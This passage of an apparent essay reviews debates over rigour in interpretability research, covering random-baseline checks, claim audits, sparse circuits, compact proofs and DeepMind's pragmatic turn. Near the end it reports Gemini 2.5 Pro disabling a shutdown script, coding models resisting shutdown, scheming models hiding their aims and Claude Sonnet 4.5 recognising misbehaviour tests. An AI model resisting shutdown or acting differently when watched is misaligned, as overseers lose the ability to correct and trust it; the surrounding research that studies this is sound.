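Stronger evidence of lax standards comes from applying a method to something that contains nothing to find. A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read, so researchers have a language model describe each one from passages that activate it. To test a description, they show a language model passages with some words marked and have it judge, from the description alone, whether the marked words activate the feature. If it usually judges correctly, the feature counts as interpretable.

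*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with randomized parameters. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A high average score therefore cannot show that the features reflect anything the network learned. The score does measure something, because it fell nearly to chance in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random input.

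The features of the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. "Responds to the word Tuesday" can be an accurate description of a feature, but it describes the text more than the network. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in the random networks they did not. A simple extra measurement therefore revealed a difference that the usual score did not show. Heap and colleagues claim only that this score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing.

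Network size also mattered. In the smaller Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that the score separated the two well. Someone who checked the score on a tiny network would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have been misled by it on a large one. This supports the critics who want realistic settings.

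In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. An autoencoder normally learns when each feature is active and which direction in the activations represents it. They fixed one or the other at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting points, and compared these versions with normally trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normally trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on one of targeted edits to the model.

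These versions could still learn a lot. When directions had to stay near their starting points, each could turn by up to 37 degrees, and the rest of the autoencoder trained as usual. The near-equal scores are better evidence that the benchmarks are weak than that normal training achieves nothing.

A second experiment supports that reading. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, so that they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. A researcher who measured only how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations would not have known that most of the features were missing.

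### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict which emotional situation it was shown. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even circuit searches can return plausible explanations of random networks.

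Their first remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network. Suppose a probe reaches some accuracy on the trained network, and *k* out of *B* random copies do at least as well. The chance of so good a result arising from random computation is then estimated as

p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

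Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict from its activations whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can presumably learn which numbers go with bad reviews. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. For the latitude and longitude of place names, the last layers of a small Pythia model passed clearly. So some probes do pass, and the test can separate what a network computes from what was already in its input.

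This kind of strictness need not push researchers toward toy tasks. Several of the comparisons Méloux and colleagues recommend work on large models and require at most one extra run of the network and no retraining. A probe for sycophancy needs examples that people have labelled as sycophantic, whether or not researchers add a random comparison. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

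Random comparisons don't solve every problem, because several explanations of a trained network can fit equally well. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, components A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. With B switched off, A still produces the right output, so A alone is a faithful circuit. B alone is also faithful, and so is the pair. Only the pair is complete, but asking for the smallest circuit rules it out and leaves A and B tied.

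More varied interventions can distinguish these explanations. If researchers force A to 0 in the real system, the output still follows X because B is intact, but the explanation that only A matters predicts an output of 0. If they force A to 1, the output is always 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts that it will follow X. Only the explanation with both components predicts the output correctly in every case. Redundancy like this may also help explain why circuit results can change with small choices in the experiment. In this example, the usual tests of faithfulness and minimality are too loose even when researchers apply them perfectly.

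### Claims that go further than their methods

Critics who think the field is lax can also point to how papers word their conclusions. Joshi and colleagues did a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of evidence. The first rung is for observations, such as an accurate probe, and the second is for interventions, such as ablation and patching. The third is for claims about what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. In this audit, the third rung also includes causal scrubbing and proofs that a mechanism is unique.

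Each claim got one rung for its method and another for its wording. "Correlates with" is on the first rung, "mediates" is on the second, and "encodes," "computes" and "the circuit" are on the third. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. If someone trains an accurate probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept, the claim has a gap of two rungs.

The papers came from major conferences, their workshops and preprints. Joshi and colleagues picked them to cover the main types of method but did not sample them in fixed proportions. They have not published the list. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, extracted the claims and made the first ratings, with some human oversight. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

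In these first ratings, 53.5 percent of the claims had a gap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent. Excluding claims whose gap rested only on a conventional phrase lowered the figure to 47.0 percent. Seven language models then separately rated all the claims using the same instructions, and they disagreed a lot. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34.4 percent of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in 41.9 percent, almost 12 points fewer than in its supervised first pass.

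The raters agreed only moderately. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a target of more than 0.6 in advance, so the wording ratings fell short. For just under half of the claims, all seven models agreed on whether there was a gap. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even this agreement may be partly misleading, because the models were trained on overlapping text that includes interpretability papers and could share biases. The result can't be stated much more precisely than "between a third and two thirds".

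A gap also doesn't mean a finding is wrong. The audit counted "may encode" as third-rung language despite the hedge, and "the circuit" may simply mean the circuit that the researchers found. One paper with such gaps described a result that several groups had replicated. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and I think they are right. But the audit does suggest that reviewers seldom insist on careful wording. The rate was 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

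In the first-pass method ratings, 150 of the 186 claims rested on interventions, the other 36 on observation, and none on a third-rung method. If the sample is at all typical, ablation and patching experiments are now normal, and tests as strict as causal scrubbing are rare.

Lee and colleagues reach an unfavourable verdict by another route. They rated four families of methods against the three standards they set for claims:

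| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to express its reasoning in concepts chosen by experts before it gives an answer. No family of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features can depend on the data. For example, one feature for refusal found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

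The table records the judgement of seven researchers, who describe no scoring procedure, and it leaves out circuits. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues say that causal and mechanistic methods produce falsifiable hypotheses more often than visualisations do. So the table is a criticism of much of the field, but not specifically of circuit studies, which are the main subject of the argument about narrowing.

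### Lax on average, strict about circuits

Most of the failures above involve probes and sparse autoencoders, and researchers use both on large models. Anthropic has trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI has trained them on GPT-4. In circuit studies, researchers ask for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and they keep using the Mary sentence. The most loosely checked work therefore seems to be less toy-like than the strictly checked work. We would expect this if strict tests attract people to easy tasks, but not if lax standards were keeping researchers on toy tasks.

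This pattern isn't proof, because there is also a technical explanation. An autoencoder can be trained on whatever activations a model produces, so researchers don't have to choose a narrow task first. Sparse autoencoders might have spread to large models under any standard of evidence. But the pattern is enough to reject the argument that strict standards can't be narrowing the field because practice is lax on average. Circuit papers can face strict standards even when average practice is lax.

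A single paper can also be held to a strict standard in one respect and none in another. Casper praised the ablation tests in the name-mover study but objected to toy tasks like the one it used. Joshi and colleagues found the highest average gap rate, 64 percent, in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, compared with 35 percent in 7 papers on applied work. These groups are small, and the audit penalised phrases like "the circuit". Still, it seems that researchers can test carefully whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour but be much less strict about whether it is the only one that does.

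If reviewers insist on a faithful circuit but accept any behaviour, the easiest way to satisfy them is to explain something like the name task. That choice would no longer satisfy them if they also insisted on a realistic behaviour, and it would lose much of its advantage if they stopped insisting on a faithful circuit. The concentration on toy tasks can therefore come from combining a strict standard for faithfulness with no standard for realism, so both camps may be right about part of the cause.

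They would still disagree about what to change. Requiring realism in addition to the current tests might leave very few circuit projects able to pass. Dropping the tests would make results like the random networks' scores more likely.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* runs into this difficulty. Its checklist calls for large models and natural data. But to judge whether an explanation has found the right components, it recommends interventions on tasks with well-defined semantics, such as a language model sorting a list. That task is about as well-defined as completing the Mary sentence. People who want realistic research still need a well-defined task to check a mechanism, so the preference for such tasks probably comes partly from verification itself and not just from lazy reviewing.

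Some of the missing requirements don't have this problem. For example, researchers who steer a model away from flattery could compare the result with what happens when they tell the model to be blunt. They could judge both with the score they already use for the steering.

### Audits and minimal rules

Explanations can be poorly checked even on toy tasks, where verification should be easiest. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that differences in their experiments had made the two papers' results impossible to compare.

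Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time after a paper appears. Practices that proved useful there would become written guidelines for auditors. Software would trace the evidence and assumptions behind each claim and warn people following that claim if an assumption turned out to be false. They say checking other people's results currently brings little prestige, so the platform would publicly credit reviews and partial results. It would need active users, which it does not yet have.

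They also warn against overly strict rules, arguing that guidelines should set minimal requirements and otherwise leave researchers free. They say nobody should treat a completed checklist as proof of quality, since it can create a false sense of rigour, and they want the system tested in practice before anyone relies on it. They answer the objection that standardisation stifles research by saying that every rule should have a logical and empirical justification, and that the community should remove any that prove arbitrary.

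That reply doesn't fully answer the worry about narrowing, because a rule can be well justified and still make some topics much harder to study than others. The sample guidelines from Lan and colleagues include running a method on a random baseline, reporting cases where it fails, and confirming correlations with ablation or patching. The first two probably add about as much work for sycophancy as for the name task, but the third probably adds much more for sycophancy. Whoever writes the guidelines would have to ask which topics each rule makes harder to study, and Lan and colleagues don't include that question in their principles for writing them.

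## The case for small, fully checked models first

Some researchers accept that strict tests confine them to small networks for now and think the field should start there anyway. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends what he calls ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand completely how neural networks work. He gives two reasons for seeking complete understanding even though less ambitious methods produce useful results sooner.

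One argument for starting with small, fully checked models is that a model's behaviour sometimes can't show which of two explanations is right. A model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims from its developers, may answer every question as an honest model would. Gao compares studying it from outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who opens a debugger often finds several wrong assumptions at once, including some they didn't know they had made.

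Gao's other reason is that he expects human-level AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them. If developers understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on a new kind of model, or they may at least see in advance that it will fail. This is plausible, but it assumes that networks reuse the same mechanisms. A strict test can show that an explanation is true of one network without showing that it is true of the next, and Gao says only that researchers might find such recurring patterns.

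Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding, by whether its techniques pass stronger and stronger tests. For features, researchers can write a description of when each one is active, simulate its activations from that description, and check that the model still performs well with the simulated values. For circuits, they can use causal scrubbing or a successor. Every technique currently scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers rely on weaker ones.

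Gao sees an incentive problem. A team that explains a simple behaviour under a harder test has done better science than earlier teams, but its circuit looks no more impressive than theirs, so nobody wants to write that paper. He thinks the field should fix this by valuing rigour much more.

If Gao is right about the incentives, researchers are currently giving up rigour to get striking results. People who worry that strict standards narrow the field describe the opposite problem. But his remedy could produce the narrowing they fear. When everything scores zero on the strongest tests, the surest way to pass a stronger test is to find a network and a task that make passing possible, or to build such a network, as Gao's team did.

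### Networks trained to be readable

In an ordinary (dense) neural network, almost every weight (the strength of one connection) is nonzero, and single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network fits the computations of a much larger and tidier network into the neurons it has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao's team tried to prevent superposition during training.

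They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

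The team then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program gives every node an on-off switch and turns off as many nodes as it can while the model still does the task well. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that carries information between parts of the network, so it is much smaller than an attention head. Nodes that are off are held at their average value over the training data.

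The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, an early layer computes one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

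These circuits pass a two-way ablation test. The model still does the task when the team freezes everything outside the circuit, and it does badly when they remove only the circuit. This test is somewhat stricter than the one for the name-mover circuit, because the team averages the frozen values over all kinds of code rather than over examples that resemble the task. It is weaker than causal scrubbing, which requires replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random pieces of code. In early experiments, that replacement alone was a much harder test to pass.

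The team also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that average and make the model close only one bracket when a nested list needs two. This happened even in the full, unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best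 dense ones.

Their detailed explanations also cover only three circuits from the 20 tasks. The team worked through these by hand, at about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple, even though all the tasks were designed to be easy. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), gives some reason to think that the readability extends beyond these circuits. It reports separate explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

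Gao's team suggests two ways to extend this work to the models people use. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In a first trial, the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. They propose doing this for narrow but important behaviours such as deception and refusal. That would answer much of the complaint that strict standards narrow research, but the trials so far involve only quotation marks and colons.

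Their incentives may also be less bad than Gao fears. ICML accepted *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as a poster in 2026, so reviewers sometimes reward a stricter test of a simple behaviour.

Even the test that these circuits pass may be too weak. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a meaningless task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same phrase about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, though there was no reason for the model to have learned it. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match the name, took about 10 nodes.

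In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example in the pruning data had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Pruning often found that circuit, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of those cases right, so it must have been using a different method. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training.

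A commenter on Drori's post explained how this can happen. A program that is free to remove any nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The commenter proposed adding an adversary, a second program that chooses which of the unwanted nodes to remove and which to leave in so as to do the most damage. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation would then fail.

### Proofs and the worst case

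Gross and colleagues describe their compact proofs of a model's accuracy as ablations that set every part of the network the explanation leaves out to its worst possible values. If the model still gives the right answer under those values, it will do so whatever values those parts actually take.

Their networks read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it and copies whatever it attends to. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that the head almost ignores the order of the numbers. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives a guarantee for the rest. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

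| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the explanation is only approximately true, and a shorter proof has to make worst-case assumptions about more of the leftover noise. In one variant, a cruder method of bounding this noise cut the guarantee from 63 percent to almost nothing.

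Because these worst-case errors compound from layer to layer, such proofs have been limited to tiny models. Gross and colleagues wanted to run every possible input for comparison, and they chose inputs of four numbers because five would have taken too much computing power. Later proofs have covered networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2, and networks that combine rearrangements of objects. The two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues cite are about the rearrangement networks.

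### Two explanations of the same small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call these rearrangements, with this rule for combining them, a group. The network has one hidden layer, and its task is to identify the single rearrangement equivalent to a given pair. There are only 14,400 possible pairs.

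Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a square grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that fits the product. Later that year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues said that they had "completely" reverse-engineered such networks and found a different algorithm. In their account, the network works by elimination. For example, one neuron might not fire whenever the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to place 4. When it does fire, it raises the scores of all the answers that don't make that move. Only the right answer has its score raised by every neuron that fires.

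Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on the same task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that each neuron had both of the properties described. Its weights came from the entries of a matrix, and it sorted rearrangements into the classes that elimination needs. But neither account explained precisely how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step as a black box, and the elimination account allowed many possible sets of weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

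The earlier explanation had left out a small set of points that each matrix rearranges. In the most common case there are five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and the network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of them, or 25 in total. This also explained why networks in the 2023 work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the rarer kind needs at least 100 neurons.

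To compare the explanations, the researchers turned them into proofs and ran them on 100 perfectly accurate networks. The proofs based on the elimination account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any network. Those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100. When the researchers inspected these failures, they found that many of the networks did not have the structure they had described, so the proofs had exposed a gap in their understanding.

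Interventions had not exposed the gap in the earlier work. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by altering the networks, and the results seemed to fit it. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network where the elimination account could not be right, and the results again seemed to fit. They also caution that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The elimination account got a guarantee of zero for every network, even though it described something real.

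Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in experimental method. Wu and colleagues' account fits the evidence better, since they used the task and design of both earlier papers and found that each had described part of the same mechanism. Resolving the conflict required finding the missing part and a test strict enough to show that it was missing, so a shared protocol would not have been enough.

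Careful researchers disagreed about a network with one hidden layer, which gives sceptics a fair reason to doubt that anyone can understand a large language model. Defenders of small models can reply that the disagreement was resolved because the network was small. In a large model, both explanations would have passed the usual interventions, and nobody could have written the proof that distinguished them. This case is the best evidence for starting small, because it also revealed a weakness in the tests that researchers use on larger models.

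But even this task is taking a long time to understand fully. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of what networks learn from it, using simplified, two-stage training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (November 2026) takes its set-up from Stander and colleagues. If researchers had to finish with each small system before moving to a larger one, they might never reach the behaviours that worry people.

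### Whether toy problems teach the right lessons

Casper's objection that a person can guess a toy task's mechanism in advance is part of a broader argument in his 2023 post *EIS V*. He divides the work into forming a hypothesis about a network and testing it. Causal scrubbing may help with testing, but forming a detailed hypothesis means writing a program that does what the network does, and computer scientists have long found it hard to automate programming for large problems. On a toy task, a person can write the program. Casper thinks we learn as little about real networks from success on toy tasks as we learn about automating the writing of long programs from writing short ones by hand.

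Even if AI agents propose hypotheses, there may be no short program for them to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Toy tasks can't test that possibility, because researchers choose them for their simple descriptions.

A commenter replied to Casper that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that help with real problems. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should eventually produce tools that can compete with other engineering methods. After six years of research on circuits, he saw no clear trend in that direction. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, he also argued that if highly capable systems might arrive very soon, many people should be working on applications.

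Others argue that basic research shouldn't have to promise applications. A commenter on the post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* pointed out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. This is a good defence of curiosity, but it applies equally to someone who studies a large model without knowing what they will find, so it gives no particular reason to prefer small models.

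A parallel debate in neuroscience offers a better reason to start with small models. *Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that researchers should develop methods on networks of a few neurons, where they can know the right answer. If a method fails on such a network, it is hard to see why it would succeed on a bigger one. In one study, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a false picture of how a network works. They developed a way of silencing combinations instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

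Toy models are most useful for weeding out bad methods. A method that fails on a toy model probably deserves to be dropped, but one that succeeds may still fail on a large network, as the standard score for sparse autoencoder features did. The essay also concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the way deep vision networks build up from edges to shapes to objects. A field can screen methods on toy models without spending most of its time on them.

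*A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, a study of a realistic model of the monkey visual cortex, distinguishes two approaches to scale. Engineers usually build something small and then enlarge it, while scientists who study nature have to ask whether they can shrink an existing system without losing what it does. Gao's team is taking the engineers' approach. Someone who wants to understand sycophancy in a model already in use has the scientists' problem, and would need to know whether sycophancy in a smaller model has the same causes.

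### Whether anyone can understand a network completely

A commenter on Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability doubted that the goal makes sense. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because models absorb more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. Requiring only that the person be able to answer any particular question, given plenty of time, leads to the same problem. To be certain of the answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires dealing with all the detail.

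Compact proofs run into exactly this difficulty, even for a network with one attention head.

The remaining option is to give up certainty and look for arguments that are much more reliable than those of less ambitious methods. The commenter used to have more hope for this, but changed their mind because of evidence that networks repair themselves after an ablation and contain heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found both in GPT-2 small. The commenter also asked why anyone who had given up certainty should still call the work ambitious.

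*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes a more hopeful view by comparing interpretability with biology. It argues that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems built by people. Networks are easier to access, since researchers can read and change every number in them. But biologists explain a great deal about animals without trying to account for every molecule, which is closer to what the commenter thinks is possible than to what Gao wants.

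Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible but defends the attempt as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded. Such a bet can justify part of a field's effort even if it will probably fail. The commenter agreed with that much, liked most of the projects Gao described, and thought several were more likely than other approaches to apply to very different future systems. The commenter suspected that the two of them might not disagree much about what people should do.

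## The case for judging research by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to share Gao's ambition of understanding networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it had dropped that goal and would judge its research by whether it helps people build AI safely. The team still expects researchers to produce evidence that could prove them wrong, but it wants that evidence to come from problems that matter for safety, and it doesn't require a circuit.

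Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave two main reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Models had become capable enough for researchers to study previously hypothetical worries, and ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours people now care about, which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

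### Goals, proxy tasks and deadlines

A project in this style begins with what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. These goals usually concern future models, so researchers can't test them directly and instead pick a proxy task that they can study on current models. Nanda's examples include working out a hidden goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. To check a proxy task, researchers ask whether success on it would make them think they were closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

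In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained why a project needs both an objective task and a North Star. The task helps researchers find out whether their ideas are true, because it is very easy for them to fool themselves, and the North Star helps ensure that the ideas are useful. The name-mover study does well on truth, since Wang and colleagues used their circuit to correctly predict which sentences would confuse GPT-2 small. To satisfy the DeepMind team, they would also have to explain which safety goal the prediction served.

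The team tries simple methods first. In one project, it wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a list of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. They added an instruction that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They ended the investigation without examining the model's activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not extend beyond Gemini.

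Researchers may also follow their curiosity, within limits. The team recommends starting in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways. It doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 small as such settings because they are too likely to have quirks that larger models don't share. Projects that still use them need a more convincing North Star and proxy task than other projects do. After a fixed period, ideally two weeks, researchers look for an objective task that shows they have found something real. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once and should then usually move on.

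These rules address the combination described earlier, in which reviewers insist on a faithful circuit but accept any behaviour. The DeepMind team is instead strict about the choice of problem and flexible about the kind of explanation, which makes the Mary sentence a less attractive subject and sycophancy a more attractive one. The call for reviewers to reward actionable findings has a similar aim, but the team applies its test when it chooses a project, before anyone writes a paper.

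### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team changed its approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. In an earlier progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale these tools to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It mostly measured progress by reconstruction, or how closely an autoencoder's features reproduce the original activations, and sparsity, or how few features it uses at a time. Using more features improves reconstruction, so a new design counted as better if it reproduced the activations more closely with the same number of features.

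New designs did improve these numbers, but the team could not say how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do. A perfect copy would have been excellent but was unrealistic. Nanda said the team had learned very little in the first half of 2024.

The team then tried detecting when a user is asking for help with something harmful, a task that people outside interpretability care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how autoencoders compared with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. They expected autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able than a linear probe to use accidental patterns in its training examples.

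They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a Google model, Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters, so a probe that relied on alarming words would misclassify them.

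The linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, and these too did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding information that the task needed.

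The features may still be meaningful despite this result. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a linear probe succeeds by combining many concepts. The autoencoder also helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison, which may have kept the linear probes from learning the formatting instead of harmful intent.

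In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reported that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions, and suggested that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. These results are not fully independent of the DeepMind team's, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the paper with Kantamneni. But other groups had also reported disappointing results on steering and on removing knowledge from models.

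The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but did not call them useless. Nanda later said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Smith and colleagues advised people who still work on autoencoders to spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more time finding out why autoencoders fail on practical tasks.

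This is good evidence that a convenient measure can steer a leading team for months. Yet the measure was not strict. It works on large models, doesn't require a well-defined task, and doesn't test whether an explanation is correct. The team followed it because they could improve the number, which suggests that ease of measurement can misdirect research even where verification is weak. A stricter test, comparison with a simple baseline, helped correct the mistake.

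### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80 percent of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with real users, so the perfect score was hard to interpret.

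As Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes, researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. They found four of them by comparing pairs of short prompts. For one direction, they took the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario." If *v* is the resulting direction and *h* is the model's activation at some position in a text, steering against awareness replaces *h* with

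*h* − α*v*

where α sets the strength. The researchers did this at every position. They also tried ten sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", four of which had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during training.

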